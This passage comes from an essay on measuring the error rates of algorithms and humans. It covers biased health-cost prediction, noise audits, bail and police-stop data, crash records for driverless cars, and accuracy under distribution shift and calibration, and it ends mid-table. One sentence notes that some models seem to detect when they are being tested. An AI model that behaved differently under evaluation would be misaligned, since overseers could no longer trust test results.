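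Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier White patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers changed only what the program predicted, from cost to a mixture of cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The changed program was a prototype, which they still had to turn into a version for everyday use.

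It is hard to imagine a comparable repair for hiring managers, so Mullainathan's contrast holds up well on this point. But experts had tested the program before and missed its fault. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used programs of this type, including this one, on how well they predicted cost. By that standard the program showed almost no racial bias. The evaluators were competent and measured error in the usual way, but their reference standard contained the same fault as the program. The researchers discovered the fault only when they linked the program's scores to blood tests, blood pressure readings and diagnoses.

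Doctors did not catch much of it either. They made most of the final decisions about who got the extra care, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random within each score level.

Rambachan and colleagues suggest that the hospitals and insurers may have wanted to predict cost itself, since their aim is profit, and that only society at large wanted to predict health. If so, the program made no mistake by its owners' standard. Testing can reveal such a conflict of aims, but it can't be used to decide whose aim should count.

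### What a tester may not get

Obermeyer and colleagues stress how unusual their access was. Companies usually keep large deployed algorithms private, so outside researchers have to rely on audit studies, the method Bertrand and Mullainathan used on employers. A closed program that limits how many queries outsiders can run is therefore not much easier to examine than a personnel office. The audit that Rambachan and colleagues describe would require a firm to disclose its full training data and training procedure to the regulator, which is more than most software buyers could demand.

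Suppliers can also replace a program without telling anyone. If a vendor installs a new version under the old name, the error rate in the hospital's files describes software that no longer runs there. By contrast, a hospital knows when it has a new nurse. Software versions can also be hard to track in driverless cars. In the United States, the cars' makers and operators must report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lets them ask the agency to keep three items confidential, including the version of the driving system. Anyone comparing this year's crashes with last year's may therefore not know whether the cars ran the same software.

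A third difficulty is that some programs give varying answers to the same case, as language models usually do, and a few runs may not reveal this. Suppose a model classifies a patient as urgent 90% of the time. Two runs will give different answers only 18% of the time, and even ten runs will all agree about a third of the time. Testers can address this by running each case many times and reporting how much the answers vary, which takes little effort. Some models also show signs of detecting that they are being tested, a problem familiar from tests of people.

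### Measuring people without an answer key

A noise audit compares several employees' independent answers to the same files. Collins, in *Noise*, describes the index that Kahneman and three co-authors used. For two employees, the index is the difference between their answers divided by the average of those answers. If one proposes a price of $200 and the other $400, the difference is $200, the average is $300, and the index is about 67%. The auditors repeat this for every pair of employees and average the results.

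Kahneman's group reported such audits for ten kinds of decision at two financial firms. The index averaged 48% over six kinds of decision at one firm and 60% over four at the other. An index of 48% is the gap between quotes of $300 and $490, and 60% is the gap between $300 and about $560. The customer's price depended heavily on which employee handled the file. Experience did not seem to make employees more consistent.

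*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that 828 senior executives were asked how much they expected expert judgments to vary. Their median answer was 10%, but the real variation can be four or five times that. This supports a weak form of the premise that human errors are harder to measure. Human inconsistency stays hidden in most workplaces, but an audit can reveal it with only some files and a few days of staff time.

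Auditors can also test people's consistency by giving them the same case twice without telling them. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies on two occasions, their ratings correlated at only 0.63. When software developers estimated the work in a project twice, their estimates differed by a median of 71%.

Although the auditors have no answer key, they can work out a minimum error rate from disagreements about yes-or-no decisions, because two different answers to the same question cannot both be right. Suppose two nurses sort the same 500 files and disagree about 100 of them. Exactly one nurse is wrong about each of those 100, so together they made at least 100 mistakes in 1,000 judgments, an average error rate of at least 10%. The actual rate could be far higher, because both nurses could be wrong about files on which they agree. Even complete agreement would not show that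 they were right.

For judgments that are numbers, a formula separates the part of the error that an audit can detect from the part it can't. Write e for the error in one judgment (the judgment minus the right answer), b for the average error, and d for the distance between this error and the average, so that e = b + d. Squaring gives

e² = b² + 2bd + d²

The distances d average out to zero, so the middle term vanishes when one takes the average over all the judgments. What remains is

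mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where the bias is the average error b and the noise is the standard deviation of the errors.

If four underwriters price the same insurance policy at $320, $360, $400 and $440, and the right price is $300, their average quote is $380. The bias is therefore $80, and its square is 6,400. The quotes differ from their average by $60, $20, $20 and $60. The squares of these differences average 2,000, so the noise is the square root of 2,000, or about $45. The squared bias and squared noise add up to 8,400. This equals the average of the squared errors, since the quotes miss the right price by $20, $60, $100 and $140.

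An auditor who didn't know that the right price was $300 would still get the 2,000 but couldn't detect the other 6,400. The total error would be 2,000 if the right price were $380 and 16,400 if it were $500, yet the audit would give the same result in all three cases, because it measures inconsistency and not errors that everyone shares.

That gap matters when conditions change. Suppose all the nurses in a department learned to read a certain symptom as a warning of severe disease, and then a vaccine makes severe disease rare. Their judgments may agree as closely as before while all becoming less accurate. Bias would grow but noise would not, so an audit repeated every year would not detect the change. This kind of audit is no use for a fixed formula, which always gives the same answer for the same case. All of the formula's error is of the kind the audit can't measure.

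Measuring shared error requires knowing the right answers. When those become available quickly and for every case, organisers can score the answers given by people and programs, as forecasting tournaments do. In many important jobs, the right answers become available only for some cases.

### Outcomes that an earlier decision hides

The selective labels problem can leave many outcomes unknown in bail cases, because the court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have come back for trial.

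Suppose a judge has decided 1,000 cases, and a researcher runs a program on the same files to see what it would have done.

| | Program would release | Program would jail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 600 people, 72 missed court | 100 people, 33 missed court |
| Judge jailed | 100 people, outcome unknown | 200 people, outcome unknown |

An error here means releasing someone who misses court or jailing someone who would have come. The judge released 105 people who missed court. We don't know how many of the 300 people the judge jailed would have come, so the judge's error rate over all 1,000 cases is between 10.5% and 40.5%. The program would have released 72 people who missed court and jailed 67 who came. Its errors on the 300 people the judge jailed are also unknown, so its error rate is between 13.9% and 43.9%. Although the program ran on every file in seconds, its error rate is no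 better known than the judge's, because both depend on what those 300 people would have done.

Nobody even knows whether the program or the judge makes fewer errors. They treat 800 of the defendants alike. The program would jail 100 people whom the judge released, 33 of whom missed court, and release 100 whom the judge jailed. It makes fewer errors than the judge only if fewer than 33 people in the second group would have missed court, and nobody has that number. A researcher might estimate it from released defendants with similar files. But the judge saw these people in the courtroom and may have jailed them because of something that isn't in the file, in which case they were riskier than their files suggest.

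A court can close part of this gap by assigning cases to judges at random. A lenient judge will release some defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed, and their outcomes show what similar defendants jailed by the stricter judge would have done if released. This comparison doesn't help with defendants whom every judge would jail.

Selective labels also affect what a program learns. Rambachan and colleagues consider judges who discriminate against Black defendants by releasing them only when their risk of missing court is very low. The released Black defendants will then miss court less often than the released White defendants, and a program trained on this group will learn to rate Black defendants as safer. A program can thus reverse the bias of the people whose decisions produced its data if the outcome is visible only after the judge acts and the judge knew things that the program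 does not. This should reassure people who fear that biased data must lead to a biased program, but it also means that a program's ratings depend on the habits of judges who may no longer be deciding cases.

### Two million police stops

Measurement is still possible with selective labels, and the best demonstration concerns human decisions. Jung and colleagues studied 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police officers between 2008 and 2011. After stopping someone, an officer may frisk the person for weapons. Officers frisked 44% of the White, 57% of the Black and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians they stopped. They found a weapon in 1.7% of frisks. Nobody knows how many weapons they missed on the people they did not frisk.

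The raw gap of 13 to 14 percentage points might have a legitimate explanation, so analysts usually run a regression that compares people who are alike in everything the officers recorded. This regression shrank the gap to 3 or 4 points, but Jung and colleagues argue that it removes too much of the gap. The officers' form includes "furtive movements", which correlates with race but predicts weapons poorly. If officers tick that box more often for Black pedestrians and frisk them because of it, the regression treats that part of the gap as explained, even though such movements do very little to justify a frisk.

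Their alternative uses the recorded facts only so far as they predict a weapon. They trained a model on frisks from 2008 and 2009 to estimate each person's risk R of carrying one, then applied it to the 1.2 million stops of the following two years. They fitted

chance of a frisk = β(group) + β(risk) × R

and read off the difference between the β for one group and the β for White pedestrians. Officers were about 15 percentage points more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic pedestrians than White pedestrians with the same estimated risk. This is larger than the raw gap, because the White pedestrians whom officers stopped were on average more likely to have a weapon. Officers also responded only weakly to risk in general, frisking more than 40% of even the least risky people.

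The weak point is R, because the model learned from people whom officers had chosen to frisk, and officers see things that they do not write down. Jung and colleagues therefore calculated how wrong the risk estimates would have to be for the gap to disappear. To gauge how large a serious error might be, they deleted twenty items about the circumstances of the stop and estimated the risks again. The estimates moved by 0.7 of a percentage point on average, which is a lot when the typical risk is 1.7%. They then let the true risks differ from the estimates by that much, in whatever pattern would shrink the gap the most, and the gap was still at least 7.5 points for both groups.

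Nothing proves that the real error is smaller than the simulated one, and the officers whose conduct was at issue filled in the forms themselves. Still, most people have no such bound for the software they use. The method needs a record of decisions, the facts behind them and some outcomes. Jung and colleagues suggest that hiring tools based on language models need the same scrutiny, because the models' training does not guarantee that their recommendations reflect how productive an applicant would be.

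### Crash records for cars with and without drivers

Crash records may well be more complete for automated cars than for human drivers. Since 2021, NHTSA has required named companies to report crashes that caused an injury or a certain amount of damage if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days. The reports can be quick and detailed because the cars carry many sensors and cameras and send data back to the companies.

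After removing duplicates and cases outside the study's scope, Jang counted 2,450 such crashes from 2021 to August 2026. The national data on human drivers come from a sample of crashes reported to the police, and many minor crashes are never reported. Of the 828 automated-car crashes in the years for which human data were also available, the language model graded only 295 as possibly reportable to the police. That count is probably too low, because the companies' written accounts omit details. In 18% of the crashes in which an airbag went off, the account did not mention the airbag, and the model graded the crash as not reportable.

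The police were involved in about half of the crashes that the model graded as clearly reportable. Jang cites a 2026 study by Teoh and co-authors that puts the share at 68%. If human drivers behave similarly, police records miss a third to a half of the crashes they should include, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Nobody can check this directly, because when two human drivers swap telephone numbers and leave, there is no report to count.

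Researchers make the comparison fairer in several ways. Teoh and co-authors applied the same standard for reportable crashes to driverless and human-driven cars. They found that the driverless cars of Waymo, the largest operator in Jang's driverless data, had a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Other researchers adjust the human figures upwards for unreported crashes, or use insurance claims, since the owner of a damaged car has much the same reason to claim whether a person or a machine was driving the other car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population.

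Even when every crash is recorded, "towed" may not mean the same thing for automated and human-driven cars. In 791 of Jang's 2,450 crashes, a tow truck took away only the automated car, and in 159 it took the other vehicle. This is odd because the automated car is disproportionately the one that is stationary when hit. The likely reason is that companies tow any car that can't resume driving by itself, however slight the damage. Injury counts are misleading in the opposite direction, because about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang calculates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes injure someone.

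The federal files also give crash counts but not crash rates, because companies need not tell NHTSA how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that the operator often has the fullest information on mileage and circumstances, but also has an interest in the result. They do not consider operators' own studies invalid, but they want the methods made public and, where possible, the results independently replicated. Severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference in their rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, which very few organisations can supply.

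Crash records are much patchier for driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person stays in charge, than for driverless cars. Private owners drive most of the cars with these systems, and some of the cars send little data back. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it, and that a company with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone. Driverless cars therefore have more complete records because of their cameras, their data links and the legal duty to report. A haulage firm that put the same equipment in its lorries and had to file the same reports would have a comparable record of its human drivers.

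## Why an error rate cannot be carried over without assumptions

The third premise of the argument for deference is that an error rate obtained in testing holds in use. A hospital that wants to check this for a newly bought program usually has two sets of records. The records from the program's old setting come with labels, the answers that count as correct. The records from the hospital's own wards have no labels, because nobody yet knows which of this week's patients are ill. In general, the hospital can't work out the program's new error rate from these two sets unless it assumes something about what has changed between the settings.

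### One set of records, three error rates

Suppose testers tried a program on 1,000 patients at its old hospital, 200 of whom were ill. One finding on the scan appeared in 160 of the ill patients and 80 of the healthy ones. The program classifies everyone with the finding as ill and everyone else as healthy, so it missed 40 ill patients and raised 80 false alarms, an error rate of 12%.

At the new hospital, the finding appears in 45% of patients, up from 24%. Staff can see the increase without labels, but not its cause.

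One possible cause is that more patients are ill. In a pure label shift, the finding still appears in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so an overall figure of 45% means that half the patients are ill. The program then misses 20% of the ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones, for an error rate of 15%.

The hospital might instead serve a different mix of patients, while the illness rates among those with and without the finding stay the same, at two-thirds and about 5%. This is called covariate shift. The program is wrong about a third of the patients with the finding and about 5% of the others, or about 18% of all patients.

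A new scanner might instead produce an artefact that looks like the finding in healthy people. Suppose 20% of patients are still ill and the program still catches four-fifths of them, so ill patients with the finding make up 16% of all patients. The remaining patients with the finding, 29% of all patients, are healthy. Adding the 4% whose illness the program misses gives an error rate of 33%.

Per 1,000 patients at the new hospital, the numbers are:

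| Cause of the increase | Ill, with finding | Healthy, with finding | Ill, without finding | Healthy, without finding | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More illness (label shift) | 400 | 50 | 100 | 450 | 150 |
| Different patients (covariate shift) | 300 | 150 | 29 | 521 | 179 |
| Scanner artefact | 160 | 290 | 40 | 510 | 330 |

In every row, 450 patients have the finding and 550 do not, so the unlabelled records are identical. A method that uses only those records and the old data must give the same answer in all three situations, so it will be wrong in at least two. Many other splits would fit the records too. If the staff assume nothing about how the finding relates to illness, the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Even if they knew from another source that exactly 20% of the patients were ill, it could still be anywhere from 25% to 65%.

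### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that this difficulty is general. Suppose the hospital knows exactly how often each combination of record and correct answer occurs in the old setting, and how often each record occurs in the new one, so that small samples are not the problem. These facts and the assumptions about the shift determine accuracy in the new setting if and only if they also determine the probability, in that setting, that each answer is correct for a given record.

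Identifying a program's accuracy in a new setting is in general as hard as identifying the best possible program for that setting, according to Garg and colleagues. One half of the proof is that if the hospital knows the chance of illness for every kind of record, it can calculate how often the program will be wrong. The other half starts with two different links between records and illness, A and B, that both fit everything the hospital knows. They must disagree about some records that occur in the new setting. We can then construct a judge that answers "healthy" wherever illness is likelier under A than under B, and "ill" wherever it is less likely. This judge makes more mistakes if A is true than if B is true, but the hospital's data are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can give the judge's error rate.

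The theorem rules out a method that works for every judge, but two different links may still give the same error rate for a particular judge, because fewer mistakes about some patients can offset more mistakes about others. Garg and colleagues overlook this when they state that in a simple two-class example, covariate shift and label shift give different error rates for every classifier. A classifier with its cut-off midway between two equally common classes has the same error rate under both. Likewise, if half the patients at the old hospital had been ill and the finding had appeared in 80% of them and 20% of the healthy, the program's error rate would, by luck, have stayed at 20% under either kind of shift, though a scanner artefact would still have raised it.

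The error rate can also change when the new records look just like the old ones. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes an example in which random errors corrupt the labels while the distribution of the inputs stays exactly the same. The program's accuracy falls, but the change cannot be detected from unlabelled data. The same could happen at the hospital. If the finding still appeared in 24% of patients, but a vaccine had halved the chance that it meant illness, the program's error rate would rise from 12% to 20% with no change in the scans.

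The same difficulty affects a more modest aim, which is to return a list of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), old labels and new unlabelled inputs do not restrict how inputs relate to answers under the new conditions. To achieve the chosen probability for every possible relationship, a method must therefore add answers to its lists that may turn out to be unnecessary.

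### Reweighting the old mistakes

If the hospital is willing to assume covariate shift or label shift, the calculation is short. It counts the old mistakes again, giving more weight to the kinds of patient that have become more common. Let m be 1 for a case the program got wrong and 0 for a case it got right. Then:

Covariate shift: new error rate = average over the old cases of (p_new(x) / p_old(x)) × m

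Label shift: new error rate = average over the old cases of (p_new(y) / p_old(y)) × m

Under covariate shift, each patient in the old data with the finding gets a weight of 0.45/0.24 = 1.875, so the 80 false alarms count as 150. Each patient without it gets a weight of 0.55/0.76, or about 0.72, so the 40 missed patients count as 29. The total is 179 mistakes per 1,000 patients.

Under label shift, the hospital first needs to know how common illness has become. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) describes a way to recover this from the program's answers. If q is the new share of ill patients, then 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.45, so q is 0.5. The equation would have no unique solution if the program flagged ill and healthy patients equally often. Ill patients get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and healthy ones 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The 40 missed patients therefore count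 as 100 and the 80 false alarms as 50, which makes 150 mistakes per 1,000.

Medicine has long used the label-shift calculation under another name. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* weights the two by the shares of ill and healthy people to get the test's accuracy, as the earlier example of urgent patients did for error rates. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable, but notes that in practice they can vary with how common the disease is. Sensitivity can vary widely even for one fixed rule. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Validation Studies on a Diabetes Case Definition* (2013) pooled six studies of a rule for finding people with diabetes in administrative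 health records, and its 95% prediction interval for the rule's sensitivity in a future study ran from under 50% to over 90%. Some of that spread comes from the reference standard, since the rule looked more sensitive when researchers checked it against medical records than against surveys.

Correcting for covariate shift requires that every kind of record that occurs at the new hospital also occurred at the old one, because otherwise the formula divides by zero. A change in the mix of patients alters the error rate only if it involves features associated with more or fewer mistakes, which *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls "prediction error modifiers". The finding is one, since the program is wrong for a third of the patients who have it and only 5% of the others. A change in the patients' eye colour would probably not matter.

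*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proposes a weaker assumption, "sparse joint shift", under which inputs and outcomes can change together, but only a few features change. Accuracy is again identifiable under some further conditions. Unlabelled records can occasionally refute one of these assumptions. If the finding appeared in 90% of new patients, label shift could not be the explanation, because only 80% of ill patients have it. At 45%, the records cannot rule out any of the three causes.

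### When staff assume the wrong cause

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured the effect of a wrong assumption. They studied a program that predicts which subscribers to a music-streaming service won't renew. If the recorded listening time falls, subscribers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a fault in the software that joins two tables may have entered zeros for people who listen as much as before.

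The researchers simulated each situation with real subscribers' data and tried two estimators that need no new labels. The first reweights old subscribers, as is done under covariate shift. The second, optimal transport, pairs new records with old ones and keeps the old outcomes, which assumes that only the records have changed, not the people. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and actual F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the program catches with the share of its warnings that are right.

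| What really happened | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator did better than assuming no change only when its own assumption was true. When both changes happened together, the service would have been better off keeping the old figure than using either estimator.

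Leest and colleagues respond by using information from outside the records, such as a log of which joins succeeded. An estimator that used this information was generally more accurate, but in a twelve-week illustration it missed a sharp drop in performance in week eight, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled for a reason the researchers did not establish.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography program in the background at 12 London screening sites in 2023, using a threshold based on data from 2016. After about two weeks, it was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, above the researchers' targets. It had flagged 6.5% in their earlier study of 115,973 women. After the researchers made the threshold stricter, the rates fell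 to 6.7% and 10%. The program's ranking accuracy had held up, but its scores had changed enough that the old threshold flagged too many women.

In the earlier study, the program flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine, compared with 6.3% on an older one from the same maker. The 95% confidence interval for the older machine's rate was very narrow, from 6.1% to 6.4%, because that machine had scanned 77,840 of the women. But the interval accounts only for chance in sampling from one population, not for a change of equipment or for any differences there may have been between the two groups of women.

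*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to correct for a new scanner without labels, by matching the distribution of a program's scores on the new scanner to the distribution on the old one. On one unfamiliar scanner, this raised sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a standard summary of both, from 0.30 to 0.65, and about 250 unlabelled cases were enough. The correction makes sense if the scanner has changed and the patients have not. Suppose the new hospital used it to bring the share of flagged patients back from 45% to 24%. That would be reasonable if the scanner had caused the increase. But if half the patients were really ill, the program would flag only 240 patients per 1,000 and miss at least 260 of the 500 who were ill.

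### Estimates based on the program's confidence

Many programs attach a confidence to each answer, and the simplest label-free estimate of accuracy is the average of those confidences. If the program in the example were calibrated at the old hospital, it would be 67% confident about patients with the finding and 95% confident about the others. At the new hospital its average confidence would be 82%, which implies an error rate of 18%. This is the same answer that covariate shift gives, because averaging old probabilities over new patients assumes that those probabilities still apply. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that the average tends to overstate accuracy after a shift, when detectors often become overconfident.

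Garg and colleagues propose a less direct use of confidence, called average thresholded confidence. They use labeled old cases to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the program's error rate. The share of new cases below the same threshold is their estimate of the new error rate. For example, if a program was wrong about 12% of old cases and its confidence was below 70% on 12% of all old cases, the threshold is 70%. If its confidence is below 70% on 20% of new cases, the estimated error rate is 20%.

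Some answers above the confidence threshold are wrong, and some below it are right. The threshold is set so that these two groups are equally large. The estimate stays accurate in a new setting as long as they remain equal.

Garg and colleagues' estimates usually differed from the true accuracy by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points across standard collections of photographs, satellite images, text and cell images. In most tests, they were two to four times closer than estimates from earlier methods. But when the images showed kinds of objects that were absent from training, the best version of the method was off by about 7 to 18 points on average. The method can also overestimate accuracy if the most clear-cut cases disappear from the new data.

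*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with a tool called MOVAL. A program trained mostly on one common class tends to be too confident about that class and not confident enough about rare ones, so MOVAL adjusts the confidence separately for each class. It also combines several measures of confidence and can estimate figures other than accuracy, such as sensitivity. The researchers tested it in 6,572 settings across six tasks: classifying two sets of everyday photographs, classifying skin lesions, and outlining the heart, the prostate and brain lesions on MRI scans.

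They report that MOVAL cut estimation error by 43% in real-world classification. In the skin-lesion test, the program had learned from one collection of images, and the researchers tested it on seven others from different institutions. The average gap between estimated and true accuracy was 20.8 points for plain average confidence, 6.9 for the existing comparison method, and 3.9 for MOVAL, which matches the reported 43%. Thresholded confidence with a different confidence measure had a gap of only 4.9 points, and MOVAL's improvement over that version would be about a fifth, but nobody could have known to choose it without labels for the new images. Seven collections is a small sample, and the other 190 shifts in the classification tests were artificial corruptions of photographs.

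Li and colleagues designed MOVAL mainly for acquisition shifts, in which the scanner, the imaging protocol or the site changes but the relation between image and answer stays largely the same. They write that it works best when the labels keep the same meaning and the patients come from similar regions and groups. MOVAL handles changes in how common each class is better than older methods do, but only within limits. When the researchers tested a photograph classifier on only its two rarest classes, the class-by-class adjustment reduced the average error of MOVAL's estimates from 27.0 points to 21.7. They state that accuracy cannot, in general, be identified from unlabelled data.

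So a hospital that has replaced a scanner, and has good reason to think its patients are much the same, can expect an estimate from a tool like MOVAL to be within a few points of the true figure on average. That accuracy isn't guaranteed for the hospital's own wards, and the tool may not always give a warning when its estimate is wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that if the link between inputs and outcomes changes, a program may still assign high confidence to answers that are now incorrect, so its confidence doesn't reveal the problem.

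Some label-free methods do something easier than estimating error rates. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one that only ranks six chest X-ray models for a new hospital. In the best case, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.943, which means that two adjacent models were swapped. Such a ranking can help a hospital choose a model, but even the best of the six may be too inaccurate to use.

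Developers can also simulate a change before it happens. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026), researchers altered chest X-rays to look as if they came from another scanner or another group of patients, then measured how much a program's performance changed. The performance changes in the simulations had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ones. The effects of a change in patients were harder to predict than those of a change in scanner. Developers can also only simulate changes they have thought of.

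### The same result for a nurse

In the proof, a judge is a rule that gives an answer for each case, so the result holds whether a computer or a person applies the rule. A nurse who judges every patient with the finding to be ill has the same 12% error rate at the old hospital as the program. At the new hospital her error rate is 15%, 18% or 33%, and we can't tell which from the unlabelled records.

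Reweighting requires more assumptions for the nurse than for the program. It relies on her standards staying the same, but she may become stricter or more lenient in a new job. A hospital can keep a program unchanged, provided the supplier doesn't update it. The nurse also responds to things that nobody records, such as how a patient looks and talks. She may therefore be wrong more often about one group of patients than another, even if both groups have the same records and illness is equally common in both. A program that reads only the records doesn't have this complication. This advantage is limited because the program's estimate still depends on the records meaning what they used to.

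In UK breast screening, researchers have checked whether human test results transfer to real work. Every reader of mammograms must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which sends out sets of sixty cases twice a year. The sets contain far more difficult cancers than an ordinary day's work, so the scores might not have reflected performance in real screening. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, cite recent work that found the scores do reflect it accurately. Researchers could establish this only by comparing the scores with readers' results on real patients, which again required labels.

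### What fresh labels cost

The remedy is to draw a random sample of new patients, find out the correct answer for each, and count the mistakes. This needs no assumption about which kind of shift has occurred, though the answers may take months or years to arrive. If a judge's true error rate is e and the sample contains n patients, the usual 95% margin on either side of the estimate is about

1.96 × √(e(1 − e) / n)

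For the three error rates in the example, the margins in percentage points are:

| Labelled patients | Error rate 15% | Error rate 18% | Error rate 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.0 | ±7.5 | ±9.2 |
| 400 | ±3.5 | ±3.8 | ±4.6 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.4 | ±2.9 |

A sample with no mistakes needs a different formula. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. A hundred labels are usually enough to tell an error rate of 33% from one of 15%, so the hospital would soon discover the artefact. To have an 80% chance of telling 15% from 18% by counting mistakes, it would need labels for about 1,250 patients. But labels also show how many patients are ill. Half are ill under label shift and a third under covariate shift, and a hundred labels will usually reveal that difference.

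Measuring an error rate takes many more screens when the disease is rare. The background trial of the mammography program in London covered 9,266 screens, and Kelly and colleagues counted 73 cancers detected at screening among them. Only those 73 can be used to estimate what share of such cancers the program catches. If it catches 90% of them, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. Narrowing that to three points would take about 400 cancers, and so about 51,000 screens.

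The sample also has to be representative, so selective labels are a problem here too. If the new hospital takes biopsies only from patients with the finding, it will detect every false alarm but no missed illness. However many biopsies it does, it will estimate the error rate at 11% when the true rate is 15% (more illness), and at 64% when the true rate is 33% (the artefact). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result about using labels to choose between programs in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*. If the labelled cases are biased enough, adding more of them makes the wrong choice more certain.

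A hospital can reduce the cost of labelling in two ways. It can use label-free estimates to decide when to pay for labels. Li and colleagues recommend manual review or extra labelling when the estimated performance falls below what the task requires, when different measures of confidence differ widely, or when the mix of classes seems to have moved far from that in the old data. The hospital can also score a nurse and a program on the same labelled cases, as Zhang and colleagues do with their candidate programs. As with the bail judge and the program, only the cases on which the two disagree show which of them makes fewer mistakes. To learn either one's error rate, the hospital must also label a random sample of the cases on which they agree.

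## What happens to stated confidence when conditions change

Many programs estimate the probability of an outcome, and staff act on that number. A ward might call a doctor to every patient whose estimated risk of deteriorating exceeds 60% and leave the others until the evening round. For that rule to work, about 60% of the patients given a 60% risk must actually deteriorate, on that ward and in that month. Ranking the patients correctly is not enough. Methods that use a program's confidence to estimate its accuracy without labels depend on the same condition.

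### Measuring calibration

Suppose the triage program gives each of 1,000 patients a 10%, 40% or 80% chance of being urgent. It was perfectly calibrated at its old hospital, but not at the new one:

| Stated chance | Patients | Urgent at the old hospital | Urgent at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 60 (10%) | 78 (13%) |
| 40% | 200 | 80 (40%) | 68 (34%) |
| 80% | 200 | 160 (80%) | 130 (65%) |

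A reliability diagram plots such figures with the stated chance on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. At the new hospital, the point for 10% lies slightly above the diagonal and the other two lie below it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each group weighted by its size:

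ECE = 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.06

The average error is six percentage points, but for the 200 patients with the highest scores it is 15 points. A program can also have a low ECE without distinguishing between cases, as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER*. If a program gave every patient at the new hospital a 27.6% chance of being urgent, its ECE would be zero, because 276 of the 1,000 are urgent, but it would be useless for triage. In their experiments, one training method left a language model with an ECE of only 0.023, but its confidence had a ranking accuracy of 0.508, hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

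Medical researchers often summarise the diagram with two other numbers, the slope b and the intercept a of a fitted curve:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the stated chance

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). When the log-odds of the observed rate is plotted against the log-odds of the stated risk, perfect calibration gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 suggests that the stated risks are too extreme, which *Calibration* explains as too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The points for the new hospital lie on a line with a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. A stated risk of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, and 0.71 × 1.39 − 0.36 is about 0.62, which converts back to an observed rate of about 65%.

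An early study by Ovadia and co-authors in 2019 showed that confidence that is reliable on familiar data can become unreliable when the data change. Evidence now also comes from programs in daily use, including the one whose slope and intercept are used in the invented hospital example.

### Four clinical systems that nobody changed

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four prediction systems at one large health-care organisation for 18 to 24 months. During that time nobody retrained them or altered their inputs, thresholds or purpose. The table gives their ranking accuracy (AUROC) and calibration slope in tests before deployment, in the first six months of use, and after that.

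| System | What it predicts | AUROC | Slope | Wait for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
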